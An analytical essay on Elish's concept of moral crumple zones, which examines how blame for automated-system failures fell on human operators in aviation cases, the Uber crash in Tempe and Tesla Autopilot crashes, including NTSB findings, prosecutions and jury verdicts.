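# Moral crumple zones and self-driving cars: Madeleine Clare Elish's concept, the Uber crash in Tempe and Tesla Autopilot

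## What a moral crumple zone is and how Elish argued for it

A moral crumple zone is a person who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had limited control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term by analogy with a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame for a failure, so the technology appears faultless and its reputation is protected.

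In the best-known case, an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. Uber had written the software and Arizona had allowed the tests, but prosecutors charged only Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over when it failed.

### From autopilot lawsuits to a general concept

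Elish developed the idea at Data & Society, a non-profit research institute, from a study of aviation she wrote with Tim Hwang. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) examined how American courts and regulators had assigned responsibility as autopilots took over more of the flying. Newspapers had long described these devices as replacements for the pilot. When a US military aircraft crossed the Atlantic under automatic control in 1947, *Time* reported that most of the crew passed the time with cards and books. Yet federal regulation kept the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft, and courts upheld the rule, rather than shifting more of the liability to the systems' designers. Elish and Hwang called the human operator a "liability sponge".

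The lawsuits they collected are more varied than that label suggests. In the early cases, the defendant was typically the airline. In *Nelson v. American Airlines*, a faulty autopilot threw an aircraft into a sudden manoeuvre and injured a passenger, and a California appeal court required the airline to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. In *Klein v. United States*, the court blamed a pilot for leaving the autopilot off in turbulence, a choice the pilot controlled. A suit against the autopilot maker Bendix failed because the equipment manual had warned about the switch at issue. But in *Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft Corp.*, an appeal court upheld a verdict against the aircraft's manufacturer because there was enough evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned. The cases therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's title, namely that whoever operates an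 automated aircraft, whether a person or a company, usually carries the liability unless someone can prove a defect, and crashes tend to destroy the evidence. Airlines don't fit Elish's concept of a crumple zone well, because they have lawyers and insurance to protect them.

For cars, the precedent was a 1969 case about cruise control. Milton Packin, a New Jersey motorist, appealed a speeding ticket, arguing that the device had been driving, and the court held that a motorist who delegates a task to a machine remains responsible for it. Later in 2015, Elish and Hwang pointed out that Packin had at least set the speed. They did so in the Quartz article *When your self-driving car crashes*, an early public use of the phrase "moral crumple zones". In a self-driving car, they wrote, driver and software share control, and designers have an incentive to leave the driver "just enough control" for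 a court to find the driver at fault in any crash.

Elish presented a paper on the concept in April 2016 at We Robot, a conference on robotics, law and policy. The announcement, University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, described the human as a component "intended to bear" the penalties when a system fails. In the full article, *Moral Crumple Zones*, published in the journal *Engaging Science, Technology, and Society*, Elish (2019) wrote instead that the human "accidentally or intentionally" bears the brunt. Under this later definition, a moral crumple zone can form without anyone planning it.

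Elish argues, roughly, that automation spreads control of an activity among designers, managers, regulators and the machine itself, while rules and habits of thought still hold the person at the controls responsible. After an accident, the first news reports and some official reports focus on what that person did wrong. As a result, the technology looks sound and the people who shaped it are overlooked.

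Autopilot certification shows how this can happen without bad faith. US guidance for small aircraft assumes that a pilot may take three seconds after recognising a malfunction to begin correcting it in climb, cruise or descent, and one second on approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported these figures. By this standard, an autopilot that leaves the pilot this much time has worked correctly, so if the aircraft crashes anyway, the pilot is the only remaining part of the system that can have failed.

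### The handoff problem and the two kinds of automation

Engineers use the term "handoff problem" for the difficulty of passing control from a machine to a human quickly and safely. A person who has only been watching must notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and act, often within seconds. This is harder because people monitor a system less closely when it seldom fails, an effect called automation complacency, and because their skills fade with disuse. Elish cites research on both effects among pilots. As a result, the more reliable a system becomes, the worse prepared its supervisor is likely to be when it fails. Elish notes that Google's self-driving car program changed direction after concluding that it could not reasonably solve the handoff problem.

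The problem arises with two kinds of car that are easy to confuse. Driver assistance that engineers class as Level 2, such as Tesla Autopilot, steers and controls speed while the human must watch the road throughout. An automated driving system, such as the one in Uber's test vehicle, is meant to do all the driving, and a safety driver sits in the car because the system is still being tested. Elish treats automation and autonomy as a matter of degree, so her concept covers both. The difference still matters considerably for blame, because the Tesla driver is a customer who chose to switch the system on, while the safety driver is an employee, and the company that built the system also decided who would watch it, for how long and with what training.

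### The argument from accidents

Elish argues from well-known accidents, comparing what the operators could know and do with the story the public heard. She does not try to add to what investigators know about the causes.

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct indicator of how much water was left, so they inferred the level from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. On April 11, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

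Elish finds a similar emphasis in the report of the presidential commission on the accident, and quotes its statement that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Her quotation stops too early, because in the next sentence of *The Need For Change* (1979), the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island finds problems with the plant's management and the federal regulator as well as with the operators. The commissioners agreed that the operators had turned an incident into a serious accident, but they denied that "operator error", the verdict of other investigations, explained the fundamental causes. They pointed to poor training, confusing procedures and a control room where more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. They also found that an engineer at the reactor's supplier had warned, 13 months before the accident, that operators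 in a similar event had wrongly turned off the emergency cooling, and that no new instructions followed. So newspapers and some investigators did blame the operators early, as Elish says, but within seven months the most prominent inquiry had spread the blame much more widely.

Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers dropped the protection that normally prevents a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, the opposite of what a stall requires. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. Once the angle became extreme, the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped, so the warning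 came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Elish accepts that the crew should have had the knowledge and the time to recover. She argues that pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation were poorly prepared to use either. American news reports led with the pilots' errors and mentioned only further down that Airbus already knew about the icing and had begun to replace the tubes.

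On May 21, 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the crash of Flight 447 and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023, finding errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the appeal judges thought the companies could have prevented the disaster by dealing sooner with known risks, including icing and inadequate pilot training. That is close to Elish's own account of what went wrong. In one of her two main examples, then, a court eventually lifted the blame from the pilots altogether, 17 years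 after they died in the crash.

### When a moral crumple zone is likely to form

Elish does not think every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a computerized radiation therapy machine involved in six known accidents with massive overdoses in the 1980s. If a technician rapidly typed a certain wrong series of commands, the machine released radiation while its display showed that it had delivered none, so the technician would give the dose again. The press blamed the computer, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer.

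She draws three conditions from the contrast. First, a moral crumple zone is likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident, whereas the Therac-25 overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, when months of inquiry had already found the manufacturer at fault. Second, it matters whether there was something the operator visibly might have done. The operators at Three Mile Island knew they had a malfunction and the Air France pilots had enough information to react, but the Therac-25 technicians could not tell that anything was wrong unless patients reported pain. Third, it matters whether the automation performed as designed. The Therac-25 did not, but at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447, Elish argues, the automation did what its designers intended, and the problem lay in the design itself or in how it responded to a mechanical fault.

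These conditions are plausible, but three accidents are too few to show which of them matter. The Therac-25 case differs from the other two in all three respects, so it is unclear which difference kept the blame off the technicians. The last condition has the most outside support because it fits the autopilot lawsuits. The manufacturer in the *Piper* case lost when the evidence pointed to a malfunction, and Elish and Hwang observed that liability stays with the operator when a system performs exactly as designed.

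Elish also applies the concept to people outside the automated system. When Google published the accident record of its test cars for 2010 to 2015, it attributed all 12 accidents to human drivers. Ten were rear-end collisions. The Quartz article suggested that the cars may have driven more slowly or cautiously than other motorists expected, in which case the drivers who ran into them took the blame for a misunderstanding between human and machine. This is the weakest of her examples. Those motorists had full control of their own cars and were responsible for keeping a safe distance. Elish allows that rear-end collisions may be the most common kind on the stop-and-go streets where Google tested, but she does not compare Google's record with how often other cars on the same streets get hit from behind, which would be needed to settle the matter.

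### What a few chosen cases can establish

Elish insists that a moral crumple zone is "more than" a scapegoat. Scapegoating suggests that somebody picks a victim, but in her account the design of the system, the certification rules and the habits of reporters can together put the blame on someone, whether or not anybody wanted that. Her concept identifies who tends to be blamed once an accountability gap exists, and she is clear that it does not explain why such gaps open. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had already listed four barriers to accountability in computing, among them the "problem of many hands", where so many people contribute to a system that no one answers for it. More recently, Goetze's *Mind the Gap* has traced the gap to the causal distance between designers and outcomes and to the dilution of agency in large teams.

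Her third qualification is that the article concerns cultural perceptions of blame, particularly in America, and not legal liability. This one is harder to maintain, because her definition includes moral *and legal* responsibilities, and she suggests that perceptions may influence the law through press coverage and official reports. She also suggests that people who have come to believe they were at fault may not use their legal rights. Both suggestions are reasonable, but the article does not test them, and in the case of Flight 447 the press and the final judgment reached opposite conclusions.

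The cases show that the pattern can occur, and roughly how. They cannot show how often it occurs, since Elish chose them to illustrate it, or that automation causes it. Elish and Hwang themselves describe a 1934 crash that could not be blamed on an autopilot. Both engines of a Lockheed Electra failed shortly after takeoff, and officials gave pilot error as the probable cause because the pilot had not tried the right fuel tank, although the airline's supervisors had never worked out the aircraft's fuel consumption and the gauge was inadequate. If investigators were already inclined to blame the person at the controls, automation may have given them new occasions to do so.

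Elish's definition includes the word "misattributed", so applying it requires an independent judgment of how much control the person had and how much blame would have been fair. Without that judgment, every blamed operator looks like a moral crumple zone, including the negligent ones, and every operator's escape from blame can be explained by saying that a condition was missing. A counterexample to Elish's idea would be a sudden, well-publicised accident in which the system worked as designed, the operator had some limited chance to intervene, and the public and the authorities still blamed the company from the start. An operator who had ample means to prevent the accident and was blamed for it would be neither a moral crumple zone nor a counterexample.

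Elish calls the concept only a "provocation", but she and Hwang had also made a forecast. In 2015 they wrote that liability for driverless cars could be expected to shift to the "operator (or rather, overseer)", even while the marketing described the cars as autonomous. Because they wrote this three years before the crash in Tempe, that crash is a fairer test of the idea than accidents picked out afterwards, though it is only one crash.

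## The Tempe crash and the prosecution of the safety driver

In 2015, Elish and Hwang forecast that liability for driverless cars would fall on the "overseer", and in Tempe the criminal liability did. Whether this made Vasquez a moral crumple zone depends largely on how much control she had, and the evidence on that is unusually detailed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's sensor data and video of both the road and the driver. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), combines them into a timeline.

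### The last six seconds

Vasquez was on her second lap of a fixed test route, and the automated driving system had been in control for 19 minutes. The car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane of a lit road. Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across the road from the median, to the car's left, where there was no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Vasquez |
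|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects an unknown object, which the software treats as stationary | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to bicycle, which the software soon expects to continue along the next lane | Still looking down |
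| 1.5 | Classification returns to unknown object, now partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classification returns to bicycle, now fully in the car's path; the system registers an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
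| 0.02 | Disengages | Takes the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record, it treated her as stationary or predicted that she would travel along a lane, and neither prediction matched her path across the road. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had continuously identified that person as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg. Yet Uber trained its safety drivers to expect jaywalkers, and the drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

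Once the system detected the emergency, it worked as Uber had designed it to. Uber had limited its braking to roughly three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. If a hazard called for harder braking, the system held off for one second so that it could check the hazard or the driver could take over. Uber added this delay to avoid violent braking for false alarms. The system did not alert the driver when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

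The system therefore had data on Herzberg for 5.4 seconds before it alerted Vasquez, but it did not predict a collision during the first 4.4 of those seconds. That failure probably mattered more than the one-second delay, because the NTSB calculated that a driver had to be braking fully about two seconds before impact to stop in time. The alert was useless to Vasquez, who had already looked up. Porter, Al-Qaddoumi and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, put the alert at about a second before the collision, which overstates how much warning the car gave.

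### What Vasquez did and what Uber had decided

The evidence against Vasquez is strong. Before leaving the garage she placed a phone at the bottom of the centre console, and a streaming service's records show that her account played a television programme throughout the drive. She looked down towards that spot for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. On her first lap she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. Uber's rules made phone use grounds for dismissal, and Arizona law forbids drivers to watch video.

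Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet on which safety drivers log unusual events. The tablet recorded no interaction for the last 19 minutes. The phone was outside the camera's view, so the finding that she was watching the phone is an inference, but it is well supported by the streaming records, the direction of her gaze and where she had put the phone.

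The NTSB concluded that if Vasquez had been paying attention, she would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and could likely have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with nothing blocking the view of Herzberg, and could have stopped in time if the driver had braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds. Measured from the radar's first detection, the driver would have had to brake fully within 3.5 seconds.

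This estimate treats the safety driver much like an ordinary motorist. Uber expected its safety drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, so an attentive one might have spent part of the available time waiting for the car to slow down by itself. Even then, she would have had a far better chance than someone who looked up with one second left.

Uber had removed several other protections. The Volvo came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. The automatic braking alone avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British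 organisation, restaged the crash with a dummy and a standard car of the same model. The car avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Volvo's systems were switched off because the two sets of radar might have interfered with each other and the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands. But after the crash, Uber and Volvo solved both problems by the time testing resumed in December 2018.

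Until about five months before the crash, a second employee sat beside the safety driver to record how the system behaved. Uber then replaced this employee with the tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. According to press reports, some employees warned managers that drivers would find it harder to stay alert alone. Uber maintained that the second employee was there to collect data, not for safety. The NTSB still regarded the second employee as a safeguard, because another person in the car might notice a hazard and would remind the driver to watch the road.

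Uber could also have found out what its drivers were doing, because every test car had a camera facing the driver. But supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible infraction. They still identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in safety management.

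The NTSB named as the probable cause "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" because of her phone. A probable cause is the agency's formal finding on why a crash happened, and it does not assign legal liability. The contributing factors were:

- Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of its drivers and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to a poor safety culture;
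- Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs;
- the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

Because Uber's test cars always had a person inside, Arizona had not required the company to submit an application or even a statement that it complied with the rules. The state had still not tightened these requirements when the NTSB reported 20 months after the crash. Pennsylvania responded to the crash by issuing guidance, asking for a second operator or enhanced driver training in tests above 25 mph.

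The probable cause puts Vasquez's conduct first and Uber's decisions second, so on its own it looks like the kind of official finding Elish warns about. But the NTSB also concluded that Uber's safety culture had contributed to Vasquez's distraction, and it addressed all six of its recommendations to institutions: two to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber. In a concurring statement, the agency's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, said that both Vasquez and Uber had become complacent about the automation. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times without such a crash, and Uber had dropped the second employee partly because the tests were going so well.

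### From the police chief's remarks to the guilty plea

The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the collision would have been difficult to avoid whether a human or a computer was driving, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows. Moir thought Uber was probably not at fault but, as Elish notes, did not rule out charges against the safety driver. The police had looked at footage from the car, but NTSB investigators who visited the road at night found visibility considerably better than the video suggested. In June 2018 Moir's department called the crash "entirely avoidable" and faulted Vasquez for disregarding her job, but again did not blame Uber.

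Arizona's governor suspended Uber's self-driving tests eight days after the crash. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May 2018 and laid off Vasquez.

The local prosecutor, the Maricopa County Attorney, withdrew from the case because of a potential conflict of interest, having earlier joined Uber in a campaign against drunk driving. Sheila Sullivan Polk, the attorney for neighbouring Yavapai County, took over. According to Fortune (2019), Polk wrote in March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but that the police should investigate Vasquez further. MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019) described Uber as "exonerated", but this was a prosecutor's decision, not a court's verdict. Polk decided eight months before the NTSB published its final findings on Uber's safety culture, although the agency's preliminary report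 had already disclosed the disabled brakes.

The case against Vasquez then returned to Maricopa County, where prosecutors announced a charge of negligent homicide in September 2020. On July 28, 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Transport Topics' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*. In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Unlike negligent homicide, it does not require proof that the defendant caused a death.

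At the sentencing, Vasquez's lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. In a statement quoted in *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, the new Maricopa County Attorney, Rachel Mitchell, described Vasquez as "responsible for the operation of a vehicle on our city streets". Her wording resembles the aviation rule that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible".

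Vasquez's offence was an undesignated felony, which would become a misdemeanor only "upon successful completion of her sentence", as Riess and Sottile reported for CNN. Her probation would have run until July 2026 if she served it in full. It is unclear whether she completed it and how the court finally classed the offence. Because of the plea and the decision not to charge Uber, no criminal court weighed her conduct against the company's.

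### Whether Vasquez was a moral crumple zone

Elish's reading of the case grew firmer over time. In her 2019 article, which relied on the NTSB's preliminary report, she said only that self-driving cars would "probably" create moral crumple zones. She described how the focus of news coverage had moved within days from the self-driving car to the safety driver, and questioned whether the safety driver's role was reasonable, given the handoff problem. In the interview with MIT Technology Review that May, she asked who bears the risk of technology companies' experiments. A year later, three months before prosecutors announced the charge, Elish (2020) wrote in *Who Is Responsible When Autonomous Systems Fail?*, an essay for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, that a moral crumple zone had emerged "in real time". She accepted that there seemed to be evidence that Vasquez had been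 looking at her phone, but asked whether it was right to hold Vasquez accountable and not Uber or Arizona.

One could object that Vasquez was simply negligent. Nothing about the car made her play a television show, Uber's rule was clear, and watching the road would probably have saved Herzberg's life. The pilots of Flight 447 were trying to recover their aircraft amid confusing warnings, whereas Vasquez neglected her main task for about a third of the drive. If she was well able to prevent the death, blaming her was not a mistake.

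The reply is that her inattention was a foreseeable result of the job Uber had designed. The NTSB calls humans "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures and describes prolonged visual distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber asked one person to watch the system alone at night, on a route its test fleet had covered about 50,000 times. It knew some drivers would pick up their phones because it had already caught 18 doing so, and it had cameras that could have shown how many others did. After the crash, Uber restored the second employee and installed a system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, both of which it could have done before.

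This reply is a convincing criticism of Uber, but it only partly excuses Vasquez. Complacency explains how a person's attention drifts, and perhaps why streaming a show came to seem safe after 73 trips. Yet she put the phone in place before the car had left the garage, and the NTSB called her longest glance a clear example of "deliberate engagement in visual distraction". If most safety drivers ended up looking at their phones, the job was close to impossible, but if few did, Vasquez was unusually careless. Uber employed 254 safety drivers in Tempe alone, so 18 violations across its operations would be a small share, but the company checked so seldom that the true number could have been much higher.

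It is hard to argue that Vasquez was blameless, and Elish does not claim that she was. But prosecutors charged only her, which can be unfair even if the charge was justified. Either an attentive driver or Volvo's automatic braking would probably have prevented the death. Vasquez controlled only her own attention, while Uber controlled the braking, the software, the number of people in the car and the checks on what they were doing. The difference in treatment has an ordinary explanation, since it is easier to build a criminal case on a video of one person looking down than on decisions spread across a company. But this difficulty is the "problem of many hands" that Nissenbaum described, and it tends to leave the blame with whoever was in the driver's seat.

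The case is a poor fit for the part of Elish's definition in which the technology comes out looking faultless. The governor suspended the tests, and the NTSB detailed the software's failures. At most, Vasquez protected Uber and its managers from prosecution, and even that is uncertain, because Polk might have declined to charge the company whatever Vasquez had done.

Porter and colleagues, who use the crash as a running example, distinguish between having duties that come with a role, causing an outcome, being legally liable for it and being morally responsible for it. They do not rule on who was to blame, but their distinctions help to show how unevenly Vasquez and Uber were treated. Both neglected their duties and helped to cause the death, but only Vasquez was criminally liable. Porter and colleagues also assume, though they acknowledge this is disputed, that institutions such as Uber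 are legal persons but not moral agents. If that is right, any moral blame for the company's part belongs to the individuals who disabled the brakes, removed the second employee and left the videos unwatched, none of whom were charged.

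## Tesla Autopilot: how regulators, prosecutors and juries have divided the blame

Uber paid Vasquez to supervise its car, whereas Tesla's customers supervise cars they have bought. Elish sees a similar gap between control and responsibility in both cases. In 2015, Tesla proposed that drivers use the turn signal to approve a lane change before the car made it by itself. The same year Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that drivers could almost take their hands off the wheel, but that they had to keep them there and could not yet "abdicate responsibility". Elish observes that Tesla emphasised the system's autonomy elsewhere, but that here "the human retains all responsibility".

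Owners are in some ways easier to blame than safety drivers, since they chose the car and aren't driving for an employer. But nobody trains them to monitor automation, and Tesla's marketing may have misled them about what the system can do. Tesla also keeps much control after the sale, because it can change how Autopilot behaves through software updates.

The first widely reported death came on May 7, 2016, when a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under a truck that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. The driver, Joshua Brown, had used Autopilot for 37.5 minutes of the trip and had his hands off the wheel for 37 of them. He would have had at least ten seconds to react if he had seen the truck. Jack Stilgoe, who studies the governance of technology at University College London, recounts the aftermath in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*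 (2017). Tesla responded that safe driving remained the driver's responsibility alone. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator that can order recalls, noted that Tesla had designed the automatic braking for rear-end collisions, so it was not expected to brake for a truck crossing the road. The agency's main recommendation was that drivers read the manual.

This closely matches one of Elish's conditions for a moral crumple zone, because the system had performed as designed and the driver was left responsible for the result. Stilgoe, who uses her term, calls the "blaming of human deficits" a common feature of self-driving car innovation. He also suggests that NHTSA might have judged the crash very differently if it had killed a pedestrian or another driver. He criticises NHTSA in that passage, although Elish cites his analysis as showing that Tesla and the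 NTSB pushed responsibility onto drivers. The NTSB took a different view from NHTSA.

### What the federal agencies found

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* attributes the Williston crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and to Brown's inattention, which it traces to overreliance on the automation. It says Autopilot's design contributed to this overreliance by letting Brown disengage from driving for so long. The agency made related findings in three later crashes.

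| Crash | Probable cause | Contributing factors |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, May 2016 | Truck driver's failure to yield; Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance | Autopilot's design |
| Culver City, January 2018 | Driver's inattention and overreliance; Autopilot's design; use of the system against Tesla's guidance | None |
| Mountain View, March 2018 | Autopilot's steering; driver's distraction, probably by a phone game, and overreliance | Ineffective monitoring of the driver |
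| Delray Beach, March 2019 | Truck driver's failure to yield; Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance | Autopilot's design; Tesla's failure to limit where it worked; NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking such limits |

Nobody was injured in the Culver City crash, so investigators could interview the driver. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), he had researched the technology and chosen a Tesla because of Autopilot. He received the manual but did not read it. He told investigators that the name "Autopilot" was inaccurate because the car did not fully drive itself. He seems to have understood what kind of system he had bought, but he called it reliable and treated it as such. The car detected his hands on the wheel for only 78 seconds of the 29 minutes he used Autopilot.

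Tesla's settings allowed this, because in slow traffic the car would wait ten minutes before warning a driver whose hands were off the wheel. When the vehicle ahead changed lanes to avoid a parked fire truck, the Tesla no longer detected anything in front and accelerated towards the 80 mph the driver had set. It warned him 0.49 seconds before hitting the fire truck at 31 mph. The NTSB found that the design "permitted the driver to disengage from the driving task" (quoted in Fortune, 2019).

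In Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a car out of its lane and into a concrete barrier, killing the driver. Tesla publicly blamed the driver's inattention, but the NTSB listed the system's steering first in its statement of probable cause. During the investigation, the agency removed Tesla as an official participant because the company had released information about the crash before investigators had vetted it.

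In the Delray Beach crash, as in the one in Williston, a truck crossed a Florida highway and a Tesla drove under its trailer. By then the NTSB had already asked manufacturers to restrict systems like Autopilot to suitable roads. Its report, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, criticised both Tesla and NHTSA for the lack of such limits.

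In Tempe, by comparison, the NTSB named only the safety driver's conduct in its probable cause and listed Uber's decisions as contributing factors. The agency thus blamed the technology more when the driver was a customer. It made a similar criticism of Ford's driver assistance system, BlueCruise, in 2026, when it found that overreliance on automation had contributed to two fatal crashes and recommended better monitoring of drivers.

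NHTSA later moved towards the NTSB's position. In August 2021, it opened an investigation into Teslas that had hit parked emergency vehicles, and it eventually identified 467 relevant crashes involving Autopilot. In 211 of them, the front of the car struck something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. Even so, the agency concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for a system they could use so freely, and that its name might encourage them to trust it too much.

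In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars in the United States to add warnings through a software update. Four months later, NHTSA began examining whether the remedy was adequate, because updated cars were still crashing and drivers could reverse part of the change.

More recent investigations concern Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that works on ordinary streets but is still Level 2 driver assistance. NHTSA opened one in October 2024, covering about 2.4 million cars, after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened another, covering 2.88 million, according to a Xinhua report carried by the Chinese site 新浪汽车 (2026). The agency was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights. These included 14 crashes that had injured 23 people. This second investigation focuses more on whether the system itself broke traffic law than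 on whether drivers paid attention.

### The Gardena prosecution and the early jury verdicts

Prosecutors have focused on drivers. On December 29, 2019, a Model S on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Los Angeles County charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. At a preliminary hearing, a Tesla engineer testified that the car had detected a hand on the steering wheel, but the data showed that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. Riad therefore met the only requirement the car checked, but he did not respond to the end of the freeway or the red light. He pleaded no contest and received probation, as Vasquez did after her guilty plea.

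Civil juries at first favoured Tesla too. In April 2023, jurors in Los Angeles rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, whose Tesla had swerved into a kerb while on Autopilot. That October, a jury in Riverside County, California, decided a case over the death of Micah Lee, whose Model 3 had veered off a highway, hit a palm tree and caught fire. Lawyers for two seriously injured passengers blamed a malfunction, while Tesla argued that Lee had been drinking, that nobody could show Autopilot was on and that the crash was "classic human error". The jury found no manufacturing defect. Because the parties disputed whether Autopilot was on, the verdict is poor evidence of how jurors divide blame between a driver and a system known to be in use.

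### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The case that went the other way arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. George McGee was near the end of a 100-mile commute in his Model S, with Autopilot engaged, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, both of whom had been standing beside the SUV.

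McGee was pressing the accelerator, which kept the car well above the speed limit. Tesla argued that this also overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. McGee admitted fault and settled with the plaintiffs separately, so only Tesla was on trial in Miami in the summer of 2025. The company said that no Level 2 system could have prevented the crash.

The plaintiffs did not need to show that McGee was blameless. As Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains, they argued that the name "Autopilot" was misleading about what the system could do. They also identified two main design defects: Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not suited to, including the surface street where McGee crashed, and it did too little to check that drivers were paying attention. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected it to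 brake for an obstacle.

The car detected that it was heading off the edge of the drivable road, according to Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash*, but it gave no alert and its emergency braking did not activate. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, testified that she did not know why. The lack of an alert and braking is harder to blame on McGee than the speed, although a driver watching the road would not have needed the alert.

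Jurors put 67 percent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. They valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, and Tesla owed only its own share:

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* breaks this down into $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the total to about $242.6 million. More than four-fifths of what Tesla owes is therefore meant to punish its own conduct rather than to compensate for losses according to its share of the fault.

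If McGee had been the injured party, the same division of fault could have left him with nothing. Under comparative fault, a jury divides responsibility for a harm by percentage, but states differ on how this affects the award. If he had sued Tesla in California over losses of $10 million, he would have received $3.3 million, because California reduces an award by the claimant's share of fault. Most states, however, award nothing to a claimant who was mostly to blame, and Florida adopted such a rule in 2023, after the Key Largo crash. A few states award nothing to anyone who was even slightly at fault.

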